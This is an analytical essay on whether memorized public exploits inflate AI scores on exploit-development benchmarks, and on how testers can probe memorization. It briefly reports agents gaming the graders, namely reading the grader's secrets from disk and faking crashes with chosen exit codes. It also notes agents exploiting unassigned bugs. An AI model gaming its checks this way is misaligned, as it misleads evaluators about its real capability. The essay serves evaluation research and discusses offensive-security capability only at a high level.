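ExploitBench uses both measures. Each time the agent submits a script, the grader runs it in three rounds with new secrets and a new memory layout, and gives credit for a primitive or for code execution only if all three rounds succeed. (These rounds are separate from the three full runs that each model had on every bug.)

Each capability has its own check. To test reading, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's code can return it. To test code execution, it picks a random name and requires the exploit to rename V8's main thread to it, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. Results leave the program through a separate channel, so printing the right number earns no credit. Lee and Brumley also blocked two ways of cheating that came up in early prototypes: reading the grader's secrets from disk and faking a crash with a chosen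 exit code.

The agent can submit any number of times and keeps credit for every capability it has earned. Repeated submissions reveal little, because the grader returns only which capabilities passed and changes the secrets each time.

Lee and Brumley say that the three-round rule gives too little credit to unreliable exploits. Unlimited submissions offset much of that penalty. An exploit that works 80% of the time passes all three independent rounds in about half of its submissions, so it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five.

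The two lowest tiers have no such protection. For these, the grader checks whether the script reaches the patched code and whether it behaves differently on the vulnerable and fixed builds. A public PoC or a regression test copied from the patch can pass both checks unchanged if it works on the grader's builds. Lee and Brumley's claim that their grader doesn't reward memorization can therefore apply only to the higher tiers.

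### The 429 hardcoded addresses

After the runs, ExploitBench's automatic audit searched the submissions for large hardcoded addresses. It found 429 PoCs with such an address, and none received credit.

The 429 cases were not necessarily all copied exploits. Lee and Brumley describe the addresses as leaked or guessed, and their typical example is 0x12345678, an obvious placeholder that would have failed under almost any grader. Other addresses may have come from the agent's own earlier attempts, and reusing one of those is the same mistake as copying an address from a write-up.

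Comparing the addresses with those in published exploits for the same bugs could show how many were copied. A match on a long, arbitrary address would be strong evidence of copying. Lee and Brumley report no such comparison, but the transcripts of the public models are online, so others could make it.

The audit's 429 PoCs also probably include none from Mythos Preview, the most important model. The audit covered 615 runs, which is exactly five models with three runs on each of 41 bugs. Five of the nine models come from companies other than Anthropic, and a footnote in the paper mentions an "existing five-vendor panel" whose protocol the Claude results had to match. If the audit covered only those five models, it did not measure how often Mythos Preview submitted fixed addresses, though the three-round rule still applied to its runs.

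### What Lee and Brumley conclude about memorization

In discussing whether they observed memorization, Lee and Brumley acknowledge that the bugs are public, that write-ups exist, and that a model could in principle reproduce an exploit word for word from its training data. They respond that each of the grader's checks works only once per round and that the three rounds use different layouts and challenges, so a PoC with an address from a write-up should fail. They cite the 429 PoCs as support.

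They base their conclusion that agents relied on technique recall mainly on the reliable runs that built primitives inside the V8 sandbox, which they contrast with reproducing a known PoC. They claim only that "the credit-granting mechanism does not reward" memorization, not that they have proved its absence in every case.

The transcripts make wholesale copying less likely. But Lee and Brumley's description doesn't specifically cover the steps from those primitives to code execution, where Mythos Preview stood out and a remembered write-up would have helped most.

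For those steps, readers depend mainly on Lee's review. The Decoder reports that Lee, who has found more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, went through the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one and compared the model to a "fairly competent" security researcher. Someone with that background is well placed to recognize a famous exploit. But the paper mentions only manual spot checks and gives no criteria for what counted as copying. A second reviewer who did not know the model's score would make the judgement more convincing.

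Outsiders can't repeat the review because the Mythos Preview transcripts are not public. Accounts also differ on who produced them. Anthropic states that it ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to the researchers behind ExploitBench, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied API credits but had no involvement in the measurements. This probably matters little for the scores because the grading is automatic, but the paper should have made clear who ran the models.

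### KEX-bench's replay tests

KEX-bench tests one primitive against a new target each time. On Linux, the agent may have to read a random value that the grader has placed in kernel memory and that changes whenever the virtual machine restarts. On Windows, the agent has to write a new 64-bit value to a newly chosen address for each task. The grader inspects the kernel to check for success rather than relying on the agent's report.

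Jang and colleagues tested the Linux graders with 108 cases, each run three times from a fresh start:

| Submission | Cases | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working reference exploit | 4 | 12 | All accepted |
| Program that does nothing | 20 | 60 | All rejected |
| Fake success message | 20 | 60 | All rejected |
| Trigger without the primitive | 20 | 60 | All rejected |
| Wrong target or value | 2 | 6 | All rejected |
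| Old target replayed after a restart | 2 | 6 | All rejected |
| Build failure, timeout or other fault | 40 | 120 | No success recorded |

The six replay tests are two cases, each run three times, so they cover at most two of the four Linux primitives. Jang and colleagues don't say which, and they did not run similar tests on the Windows grader.

An answer tied to an old 64-bit value has practically no chance of matching a new one. The six tests mainly confirm that the software changes and compares the values correctly, so their small number matters less than it would if the result depended on chance.

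The replayed submissions were answers to the grader's earlier targets, not published exploits. In the first row of the table, which is more relevant to remembered exploits, the four reference exploits passed all 12 runs, even though each run began from a fresh start. If a model remembered such an exploit in full, the new targets would not stop it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting replays cannot rule out memorized knowledge of a vulnerability, a write-up or an exploit.

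### ExploitGym's flag and agent judge

ExploitGym grades in two stages. The agent must first capture a hidden flag, which the environment generates anew for each target. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run, the task files and everything the first agent produced, and judges whether the success was legitimate.

Wang and colleagues define a success as an exploit that uses the intended vulnerability. They say the judge should reject unrelated shortcuts, such as exploiting a different, easier bug or reproducing a known public exploit. ExploitGym's stated rules are therefore stricter about copying than those of the other two benchmarks, whose graders don't consider where an exploit came from.

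The reported results cover only the first example. Wang and colleagues had experts check 59 runs that had captured the flag, and two of the paper's authors independently labelled whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended bug. They excluded one run because both were unsure. A judge using Codex and GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label on all 58 remaining runs, and a judge using Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The labels didn't record whether the agent had copied a public exploit, so the validation shows that the judges can identify whether an exploit triggers the intended bug, but not that they can recognize copying.

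A judge that only checks whether an exploit uses the intended bug would accept a copied public exploit for that bug. To detect the copying, the judge would need information about the public exploit, and Wang and colleagues do not list public exploits among the materials they gave it.

The gap between captured flags and successes doesn't measure copying either. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but had 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but had 120, because both often used a bug other than the assigned one. In the runs Wang and colleagues inspected by hand, the agent usually came across a more useful bug near the assigned one. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug was not exploitable and searched for another.

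For most models, both judges scored every captured flag, 313 in all. They agreed on 294, and people decided the other 19. Anthropic carried out the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge scored them, so how far readers can trust Mythos Preview's 157 successes depends on that judge's accuracy. In the validation, it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used another bug. At that rate, about 5 of the 157 successes would be mistakes. That correction is small, but 28 examples are too few to estimate the error rate well.

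Randomization also does little to protect ExploitGym's main results from copied exploits. Wang and colleagues switched off the defences that randomize addresses, so much apart from the flag stays the same from run to run. The kernelCTF tasks use material from a programme that supplies the original kernel image, so a public exploit may closely fit the task's build.

In reruns of the successful tasks with the defences on, GPT-5.5's kernel successes fell from 22 to 8 and Mythos Preview's from 12 to 3. The drop is weak evidence for or against copying. It might suggest that copying was rare, because a copied kernelCTF exploit should presumably have worked despite randomized addresses. But the same setting also blocks user namespaces, a kernel feature that some exploits need, and success varies from one attempt to the next.

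### Why an adapted exploit still passes

The three graders differ in what they change, but each leaves some copied work that can still earn credit.

| | What changes | Check for copying | Copied work that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Secrets, test objects and memory layout in every round | Search for hardcoded addresses | Public triggers in the lower tiers; adapted exploits; scripts written for this grader |
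| KEX-bench | Target address or value | None beyond the new targets | Adapted exploits; remembered reference exploits |
| ExploitGym | The flag | Agent judge, not validated for copying | Adapted exploits for the intended bug, if the judge does not recognize them |

A well-made public exploit may already find the addresses it needs as it runs, especially if it is a v8CTF entry, which has to work reliably on Google's servers. Such an exploit would still fail if an agent submitted it to ExploitBench unchanged, mainly because it doesn't use the grader's special functions. But an agent that remembered the exploit could keep the difficult parts and rewrite the code that reports to the grader.

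Jang and colleagues provide direct evidence that agents can adapt existing exploits to new targets. In a separate study of how to build new tasks, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 full exploits from Google's public collection and had it turn them into solutions for their Linux graders. It produced 16 passing solutions that covered 10 of 16 CVEs.

But adaptation was difficult. The agent failed to pass on the other six CVEs. In one case, it crashed the kernel repeatedly without steering it to the address the grader had chosen. In another, it could not build the test environment, so that failure is not evidence about the exploit. A success based on a remembered exploit can therefore still show some skill, though less than the score suggests.

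The choice of goal also affects how useful an old exploit is. Human experts picked 20 goals for the same CVEs, and the agent reached 9. It reached 7 of the 12 that involved leaking the kernel's address or taking control of execution, but only 2 of the 8 that involved reading or writing a memory block the grader monitored. Many full exploits leak an address as an intermediate step, so an agent can reuse that part. Reaching the grader's memory block requires more new work. The samples are small and the agent sometimes chose another goal, but a builder who wants to limit the value of public exploits should prefer goals that those exploits don't reach along the way.

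None of these measures protects against solutions written for the benchmark itself. ExploitBench's public transcripts contain scripts that call the grader's functions and fetch each round's new secrets. The builds are fixed, so a later model that had memorized a successful script could submit it unchanged and pass. After publishing solutions, a benchmark builder would need to change the build or the way scripts communicate with the grader, and keep some bugs private.

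### Signs of adaptation in a transcript

An adapted exploit rarely looks like a copied file. The agent may take its plan from a write-up, then spend many turns fitting it to the target kernel or browser build. Most of the transcript will be real debugging, and the final code may share few lines with the original.

A KEX-bench run on CVE-2022-0185, a Linux bug, shows why copying is hard to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the task without a PoC in 174 tool calls. It planned to use the bug to read data from a neighbouring object, looked up the missing details of this kernel in a debugger, and calculated the address it needed from the leaked data. Jang and colleagues conclude that the exploit relied on evidence from the target and did not replay a fixed template. This is true of the addresses and measurements, which came from the debugger. But the bug had been public for about three years before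 the model's stated cutoff, so the overall plan could have come from a write-up, and the transcript would look much the same either way.

A failed run can be more informative. On CVE-2023-4004, Claude Opus 4.6 triggered the bug reliably but spent most of its 200 calls trying a kind of memory object that could not work. The known solution uses another kind from the same part of the kernel. If that solution was in the training data, the model evidently did not recall the decisive step of choosing the right object.

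Some details do point towards adaptation:

- The agent states an unusual fact about the bug before it has read any file or run any command that could reveal it.
- Its code contains a value that is wrong for the test build but right for the build in a public write-up, and the agent corrects it later.
- The exploit includes a step, comment or variable name that has no purpose in the test but matches a published version.
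- The agent chooses the right approach to the hardest part at once, and nearly all its later errors concern version differences or the grader's interface.

The wrong value from another build is the strongest of these signs, because an agent working only from the task files would have little reason to choose it. Finding the right approach without false starts is the weakest, since a skilled researcher may also see it quickly. Common names such as "addrof" and "fakeobj" are not evidence, because V8 researchers routinely use them for two of the basic primitives and ExploitBench includes them in its list of capabilities.

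To judge whether a model copied its exploit, a reviewer needs the public exploits as well as the transcript, and some idea of how similar two independent solutions would be. Exploits for the same bug often resemble one another because there are few workable ways to exploit it. Comparing the model's code with an exploit published after the model's training cutoff would give a rough baseline. If the code is much closer to an exploit from before the cutoff, the model is more likely to have copied it.

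Testers could use controlled runs to check whether a judge, human or AI, can tell when an agent has adapted a public exploit. They would give the agent the exploit in only half the runs, using bugs from after the cutoff so that it could not remember the exploit in the other half. The judge would then see only the later work, with the supplied exploit and any mention of it removed, and try to identify the runs that had it. This would test the part of ExploitGym's rule that the 58 human labels did not cover. A judge that passed could still miss cases in which a model uses what it remembers without writing it down, so testers also need to ask the model directly what it knows about the bug.

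## Testing what the model remembers about a bug

A memorization probe tests what a model can say about a bug without seeing the code or using tools. The tester turns web search off and asks about the bug in a fresh session, separate from the benchmark run, so that the questions don't remind the agent of anything before it starts work. Two related checks look for signs of recall in finished runs. The table starts with the method that needs the fewest resources.

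| Method | What counts as a hit | Control | What a hit suggests | What a miss leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the bug by its identifier | A specific detail from an answer key | Post-cutoff bugs and invented identifiers | The model connects the identifier with facts about the bug | The model may know the bug under another name |
| Ask for the rest of a public patch or reproducer | An exact match on rare details | Patches and reproducers from after the cutoff | The text was probably in the training data | The model may remember the idea but not the wording |
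| Measure token probabilities | A score above a threshold set on texts the model cannot have seen | Similar texts from after the cutoff | Very little on its own | Almost everything |
| Compare the agent's code with public exploits | More overlap than independent exploits usually have | Exploits published after the cutoff | The agent copied or closely adapted an exploit | The agent may have followed a remembered plan in new code |
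| Search transcripts for early facts | A fact the agent states before it could have read it or worked it out | Transcripts for post-cutoff bugs | Memory played a part in this run | The agent may have used its memory without mentioning it |

The first three methods can show that a model knows something about a bug, but not that the knowledge helped it during the benchmark.

### Asking about a bug by its identifier

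The tester gives the model only the CVE number and asks for the affected function, the cause and the fix. The tester has to write the answer key before asking, because a vague answer can look right in hindsight. For example, "type confusion in V8" describes so many Chrome bugs that it should get no credit.

Asking about invented CVE numbers shows how readily the model makes things up. If it describes a nonexistent bug as confidently as a real one, its confidence isn't evidence that it remembers the real one. An invented bug has no right answer, so the tester estimates how often guesses are correct by asking the same questions about bugs disclosed after the training cutoff. If the model names the right function for 12 of 40 old bugs and 3 of 40 new ones, guessing probably explains about three of the 12.

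The closest precedent comes from software engineering. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and a description of a bug, but no code, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file changed in the real fix. They also removed functions from the code, asked eight of the models to write the missing functions, and measured how much of the result matched the original word for word.

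| Source of the tasks | Right file, OpenAI's o3 | Right file, o3, when the description has no file path or import | Word-for-word overlap, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

(The abstract puts the best file score on the other projects at 53%, but the paper's chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

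Accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers, and 59% on newer issues. A model that knows how a project is organized can often guess the file from the description, so the 76% alone is not strong evidence of memorization. Only the gap of 17 points, or 20 without the descriptions that contain paths or imports, might come from having seen the particular tasks.

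Even the gap is hard to interpret. The reviewers who put together SWE-bench Verified removed tasks with unclear descriptions, so the right file may be easier to guess there. On the other hand, most of the "newer" issues are newer than SWE-bench (2023) but not necessarily newer than the models' training data. If that data included some of them too, the gap understates memorization.

A tester who asks a model about V8 bugs would face the same problem, because general knowledge of V8 may be enough to name the right source file. Details such as the exact condition the fix added are better evidence that the model remembers the bug.

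### Hints, refusals and lucky guesses

A model can have memorized details of a bug and still fail to give them when prompted with only the CVE number. Its training data may have included the patch without that number, or it may need another detail in the prompt to recall the rest. The tester can therefore add information step by step and record the step at which each fact first appears in the model's answers.

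*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models remember about the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each bug description into pieces, from broad to specific, and revealed them round by round. They checked whether the model had added anything correct that was not yet in the prompt, and graded it on four levels: nothing useful, the affected file or function, the logic of the fix, and details of the patch or its tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test details on more than 18%.

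Ordinary familiarity with the projects probably accounts for a good deal of the 65%, because naming a file is enough to count and o3 could do that for most of Liang and colleagues' newer issues. Patch details are harder to guess. But Chen and colleagues don't report running this probe on tasks created after the models' release, so the share of correct guesses is unknown for both file names and patch details.

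Disguising the projects lowered the models' success rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but did not lower it on tasks created after the models' release. Familiarity with the original projects therefore seems to have helped, though the models still solved most of the tasks they had solved before.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more persistent probe. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the real fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away too much.

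All three models reproduced the fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks, so the audit shows contamination but not how common it is. OpenAI used the same method on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases, with no model producing a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI's three published examples differ in strength:

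- Gemini received only a task's identifier and reproduced the change to a username check in Django, a web framework, including the line numbers. It is hard to see how it could have done this without memory.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The real fix deleted those lines, so they had been part of Astropy's public source code. The prompt also described what the fix did. The model clearly remembered the old code, but may not have remembered the fix.
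- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines of the real fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines in an earlier place in the function. This could be imperfect memory or a good guess.

Hints also make false positives more likely, because a description can contain the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches an agent wrote for SWE-bench, which found that the bug description contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. A tester should therefore credit only facts that the model has not already been shown during the test, and give equally detailed hints for the post-cutoff bugs.

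A model with strict cybersecurity safeguards may refuse to discuss an exploit it remembers, which produces a false negative. Questions about the bug's cause and fix are less likely to trigger a refusal than questions about the attack, and they are usually enough to show whether the model remembers the bug. The tester should report refusals separately instead of counting them as misses.

### Continuing a public patch or reproducer

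In a completion probe, the tester shows the model the beginning of a public text and asks for the rest. This can reveal memory of a patch that the model doesn't connect with any identifier. Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each place that a fix changed, without describing the bug. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced the new code exactly in at least one place. The share ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

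The test covered only SWE-bench Verified. Some fixes are a single obvious line that a good programmer might write from the preceding code, so not every match is evidence of memory. Running the same test on fixes from after the model's training cutoff would have shown how often a model matches a fix that wasn't in its training data.

The removed-function test does have comparison tasks. Models saw the bug description, the function's name and the rest of the file. Liang and colleagues then compared runs of five consecutive tokens (the words, parts of words and symbols that a model processes):

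overlap = matching five-token runs / all five-token runs in the model's answer

Claude 4 Opus's overlap on newer issues was about half its overlap on SWE-bench Verified (last column of the table). Overlap is better evidence of memory than the file test, because the same function can be written in many ways, but usually only one or a few files contain the bug.

Liang and colleagues also subtracted the overlap between each model's code and the buggy version of the function from its overlap with the fixed version. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the buggy version. A tester can use the same subtraction for n-days. The vulnerable code of an old V8 bug may have been public for years before the patch, so reproducing the function doesn't show that a model remembers the patch unless its answer is closer to the fixed version.

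The choice of text matters as much as the scoring. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) asks models to complete single words from a project's code. It favors words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the preceding text, and it takes them from passages that recur within the project because models memorize repeated text more easily. If only one or two copies of a public reproducer exist online, a model can fail to continue it even though it was in the training data.

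VEX-Bench is the only security benchmark discussed here with a published completion probe. Its cases come from pull requests, which are public proposals to change a project. Shi and colleagues first read the titles, descriptions and discussions behind all 75 cases. Three discussed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the label the benchmark's experts had assigned.

They then chose 19 pull requests that people had written before the models' cutoffs and that were long enough to test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue the text of each without tools or web access. Of the 38 attempts, 31 didn't match and six were refusals or empty. The remaining attempt matched exactly for ten tokens, but the pull request was repeating its own title, which was already in the prompt.

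Shi and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful evidence of memorization. That is fair for word-for-word reproduction, but the sample is small. All six refusals or empty replies came from GPT-5.5, which leaves it with 13 usable answers. Even Opus 4.6, which missed all 19 times, could have a true recall rate of up to about 15%.

The probe also covers only the pull requests. A model that can't continue any of them could still know the CVE in detail from advisories and blog posts. That matters less for VEX-Bench, where agents may look up the CVE anyway, than it would for an exploit benchmark.

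### Measuring token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Membership inference uses these probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. A model should assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a text if it was trained on that text.

Min-K% Prob, a widely used method, looks only at the most surprising part of the text. Even an unfamiliar text contains many easy tokens, such as brackets and common words, and averaging over all of them would hide the difference. The method takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, often with K set to 20, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

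Min-K%(x) = (1 / |M|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the tokens in M, the set of least likely tokens in the text x, and |M| is the number of tokens in M. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. For a line of ten tokens and K = 20, M contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is about −3.9. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, and the method would rate the line as more likely to have been in the training data.

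The tester needs texts from after the model's training cutoff to set the threshold. They should be the same kind of text as those being tested, such as other V8 patches. Even then, the model may predict newer patches less well only because they use newer function names, and the tester can mistake this for a sign that the model had seen the older patches.

Wu and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob and three similar methods on six bug-fixing benchmarks, using models whose training data they could check. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen contaminated task higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the four methods typically did no better.

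Some of the labels behind this result are doubtful. Wu and colleagues checked them against The Stack v2, a public dataset that runs to September 2023, but two of their three models, StarCoder and CodeGen2, came out that May. StarCoder2, which was trained on that dataset, gave similar results, so the main finding probably holds.

One example suggests why these methods do so badly on patches. A fix in Astropy changed a single value in one line, and the methods gave the old and new versions almost the same score. Many security fixes are nearly as small.

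Min-K% Prob also needs the model's token probabilities. Developers of closed models usually return only text, so outsiders can't run the test on Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. They can run it on open-weight models, but a positive result would mean little without support from another probe.

Wu and colleagues' own method needs only the model's text output. It uses the rare-word questions to judge whether a project was in the training data, then checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the training cutoff. Its AUC was around 0.9. But it would add little for browser and kernel bugs, because most models have almost certainly seen the source code of V8 and Linux. If most fixes stay in the code, the method would mark nearly every bug fixed before the cutoff as contaminated. It also can't detect write-ups and exploits published elsewhere, which usually matter more when the task supplies the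 patch.

### Checking the agent's code and transcripts

After an agent succeeds, the tester can compare its exploit with public ones. Liang and colleagues' overlap measure is a reasonable start, but it divides by the length of the model's answer. If an agent copies 150 five-token sequences from a public exploit into a program that contains 2,000, the overlap is only 7.5%, even if the copied sequences include the hardest step. The tester should therefore also calculate what share of the public exploit's rare sequences appear in the agent's code.

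Exploits published after the cutoff again provide the baseline for normal overlap. Public exploits for similar bugs can show how much of that overlap comes from shared helper functions.

Wu and colleagues warn that comparing a model's fix with the real one can mislead, because a model can work out a very similar fix by itself, or remember the logic and write it differently. Long agent runs make the comparison less reliable, so the tester should compare early drafts as well as the finished exploit.

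Searching transcripts takes more work. The tester lists specific facts from the public write-ups and notes where the agent could first have found each one (the prompt, a file or a command's output). A fact counts as a hit if the agent states it before that point and could not easily have worked it out. The ExploitBench prompt includes the patch, so only facts that appear in neither the patch nor the description can count.

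OpenAI came across a hit of this kind before its audit. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and included a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes included this information, so the model may have remembered the documentation rather than the benchmark, but it still had an advantage that the task wasn't meant to provide.

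Such tasks may be fairly common. In the same post, OpenAI reports that experts reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. If a model solves a task that can't be solved from the information given, that is a reason to check whether it remembers the answer.

Searching a transcript and finding no facts about the bug that the agent stated before it could have discovered them is still weak evidence that the model remembered nothing, especially since many developers show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. Running the same search on bugs disclosed after the model's training cutoff shows how often an agent guesses such facts by luck.

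### A probe for a syzbot bug

No one appears to have published a memorization probe for browser or kernel n-days, though a paper's appendix could easily contain a small one. Lee and Brumley base their remarks about recall on their grader and on what agents did in the transcripts. Syzbot bugs would be convenient to start with because their reports have a standard format and clear dates.

A syzbot report's title usually gives the type of crash and the function where it happened, so it reveals part of the answer. Each report also has an identifier, a long string of letters and digits that developers often copy into the commit message of the fix. The tester could proceed as follows:

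1. Choose a bug from before the cutoff and write eight questions whose answers are not in the title. They could ask for the file that the fix changed, the function it changed, the cause, the title of the fix, its author, the month it became public, the older commit that introduced the fault, and one unusual number in the reproducer.
2. Ask each question in a new session, first with only the identifier and then with the title as well.
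3. Ask the same questions about at least 30 post-cutoff bugs from the same part of the kernel, and about a few invented reports.
4. Grade all the answers against the key without knowing which group each bug belongs to.

The tester should pick a number from the reproducer that is specific to this bug, because syzbot's C programs contain a lot of standard code that the fuzzer adds to many of them.

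Suppose that the model answers 10% of the questions correctly for the newer bugs and four out of eight for the old one. Wu and colleagues use a binomial formula to judge their rare-word questions, and it works here too. The chance of at least four correct answers by guessing alone is:

p = Σ C(8, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁸⁻ⁱ, for i from 4 to 8, ≈ 0.005

C(8, i) is the number of ways to get i of the eight answers right. The formula treats the answers as independent, which is only roughly true because a model that guesses the right file can guess the function more easily. If the model also gets at least four answers right on several of the newer bugs, the real chance of doing so by luck is higher than 0.005. Even at 0.005, a tester who probed all 193 kernel bugs in ExploitGym should expect about one such result by luck.

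Of the eight answers, those about the cause and the fix matter most to the score in ExploitGym, which supplies the reproducer but not the patch. Correctly recalling the number from the reproducer would still suggest that the report was in the training data. A model that gets nothing right may recognize the bug once it is given the kernel's source code, so the tester should repeat the questions with the vulnerable function included before recording no detected recall for the bug.

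## Estimating how much a score is inflated and reporting it

To estimate how much memorization inflates a score, a tester needs to know what share of the bugs the model has memorized and how much memorizing a bug raises the model's chance of success. Memorization probes give a rough minimum for the share. The tester can estimate the increase in success by giving the model public material about the bugs and measuring how much the score rises.

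### What a supplied PoC is worth

Of the three exploit benchmarks, only KEX-bench has published results from such an experiment. When Jang and colleagues added a reference PoC, successes rose from 37 to 113 out of 495 across all agent-model pairings, and from 15 to 31 out of 45 for the strongest pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

Most of the gain went to models that were already fairly capable. Four of the eleven pairings account for 58 of the 76 extra successes, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code solved nothing with or without the PoC. So contamination will probably widen the gap between a strong model's score and a weak model's if both remember the same PoCs.

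The PoC also seems to have helped in different ways on the two platforms. Without it, Opus 4.6 triggered the bug in 7 of the 11 Linux tasks it failed. With it, the model solved nine more Linux tasks, so at least five of the new successes were on bugs it could already trigger. For those bugs, the PoC presumably helped by hinting at which objects to use or how to arrange memory. On Windows, the model's score rose from 1 to 8 with the PoC. Without it, the model failed to reach the faulty code in 14 of 20 tasks, so the trigger itself probably mattered more.

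These gains are only a rough guide to the value of memory. A supplied PoC is complete and exact, whereas a model may remember only part of one, or a version for another build. It may also remember more than a PoC, such as a full exploit. Jang and colleagues don't say how complete their reference PoCs are, and remembered write-ups may also have helped in the runs with a PoC.

### A sensitivity calculation for Claude Opus 4.6

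Nobody has measured how many KEX-bench bugs Opus 4.6 remembers, but a tester can calculate what its score would mean under different assumptions. Let m be the share of bugs that it remembers as well as if it had the PoC in front of it. The observed success rate is then a mixture:

observed = m × assisted + (1 − m) × clean

"Assisted" is the success rate with the PoC, and "clean" is the rate on bugs the model doesn't remember. Solving for the clean rate gives:

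clean = (observed − m × assisted) / (1 − m)

The observed rate is 15/45, or 33%, and the assisted rate is 31/45, or 69%. If the model remembered 20% of the bugs, the clean rate would be (0.333 − 0.2 × 0.689) / 0.8, or about 24%. If it remembered 15/31 of the bugs, or 48%, memory could explain the whole score.

| Tasks | Without PoC | With PoC | Clean rate if m = 10% | Clean rate if m = 20% | m that would explain the whole score |
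|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 33% | 69% | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| 25 Linux | 56% | 92% | 52% | 47% | 61% |
| 20 Windows | 5% | 40% | 1% | Below zero | 13% |

The result for Windows is negative because memory alone would produce 1.6 successes on average, and only one occurred. That difference could easily be chance, so it remains possible that Opus 4.6 remembered 20% of the PoCs, but much larger shares fit the result poorly. If it remembered 10 of the 20 PoCs and had a 40% chance of success with each, it would solve at most one task only about 5% of the time. Its failure to reach the faulty code in 14 tasks also suggests that it did not remember many working triggers.

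Memorization could explain more of the Linux results, because at least 16 of the 20 Linux CVEs have a full exploit in Google's public collection, and those CVEs account for 20 of the 25 Linux tasks. But a model has not necessarily memorized an exploit just because it is public. Opus 4.6 failed 11 Linux tasks without the PoC, so at least six of its failures were on bugs with a published exploit.

The calculation depends heavily on how much remembering an exploit raises the chance of success. If remembering a full exploit guaranteed success, a 20% share of remembered tasks would lower the clean rate to 17%, and a 33% share would explain the whole score. Guaranteed success is an extreme assumption, because agents can fail to adapt even an exploit they are given, as Jang and colleagues found when they used full exploits to build new tasks.

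It also assumes that the remembered bugs are typical of the set. A famous bug may be one that the model could have exploited anyway, in which case remembering it adds little. A more general formula is:

inflation = m × (success rate with memory − success rate without memory)

Both rates refer to the remembered bugs. If memory never makes the model worse, the difference between them lies between 0 and 1, so remembering 20% of the bugs inflates the score by at most 20 percentage points. The clean rate for Opus 4.6 would then be between 13% and 33%. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on how closely memory resembles a supplied PoC.

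The value of m is uncertain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Samuel, Zhou and Zou that found that methods of detecting contamination agreed very little. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation for several values of m instead of relying on one probe. *Beyond Accuracy* also concludes that detecting and reducing contamination before a test isn't viable. That seems too pessimistic for n-days, because testers can reduce contamination without a detector by using bugs from after the training cutoff.

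Chance adds at least as much uncertainty as these assumptions. With 15 successes in 45 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 48%, even with no contamination. The nine-point correction for m = 20% is smaller than that margin of error.

### Measuring the gain for each kind of material

A single figure for the gain from contamination hides large differences between the effects of a remembered patch, a blog post and a finished exploit. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly argues that, for benchmarks in general, exact copies, paraphrases, source documents and discussions of a test inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

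A tester could measure the gain separately for each exposure level. The agent would attempt the same bugs several times in fresh sessions, first with the patch alone, then with a trigger, an explanation and finally a working exploit. The bugs should date from after the model's training cutoff, because otherwise the model may remember the material the tester is withholding. The tester may have to write some of the material, since many new bugs have no public write-up.

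ExploitGym already has most of the necessary controls. Wang and colleagues built its tasks so that testers can include or withhold the description, PoC and patch independently. Their main results use only the default setting, which withholds the patch. Running the same tasks with the patch would show how much remembering a patch could raise an ExploitGym score.

Suppose a model remembers explanations for 10% of the bugs and working exploits for another 10%. If remembering an explanation raises its success rate on those bugs by 10 points and remembering an exploit raises it by 60, the total inflation is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 60, or 7 points. Six of those points come from the exploits, so the tester should put most of the effort into finding out how many exploits the model remembers.

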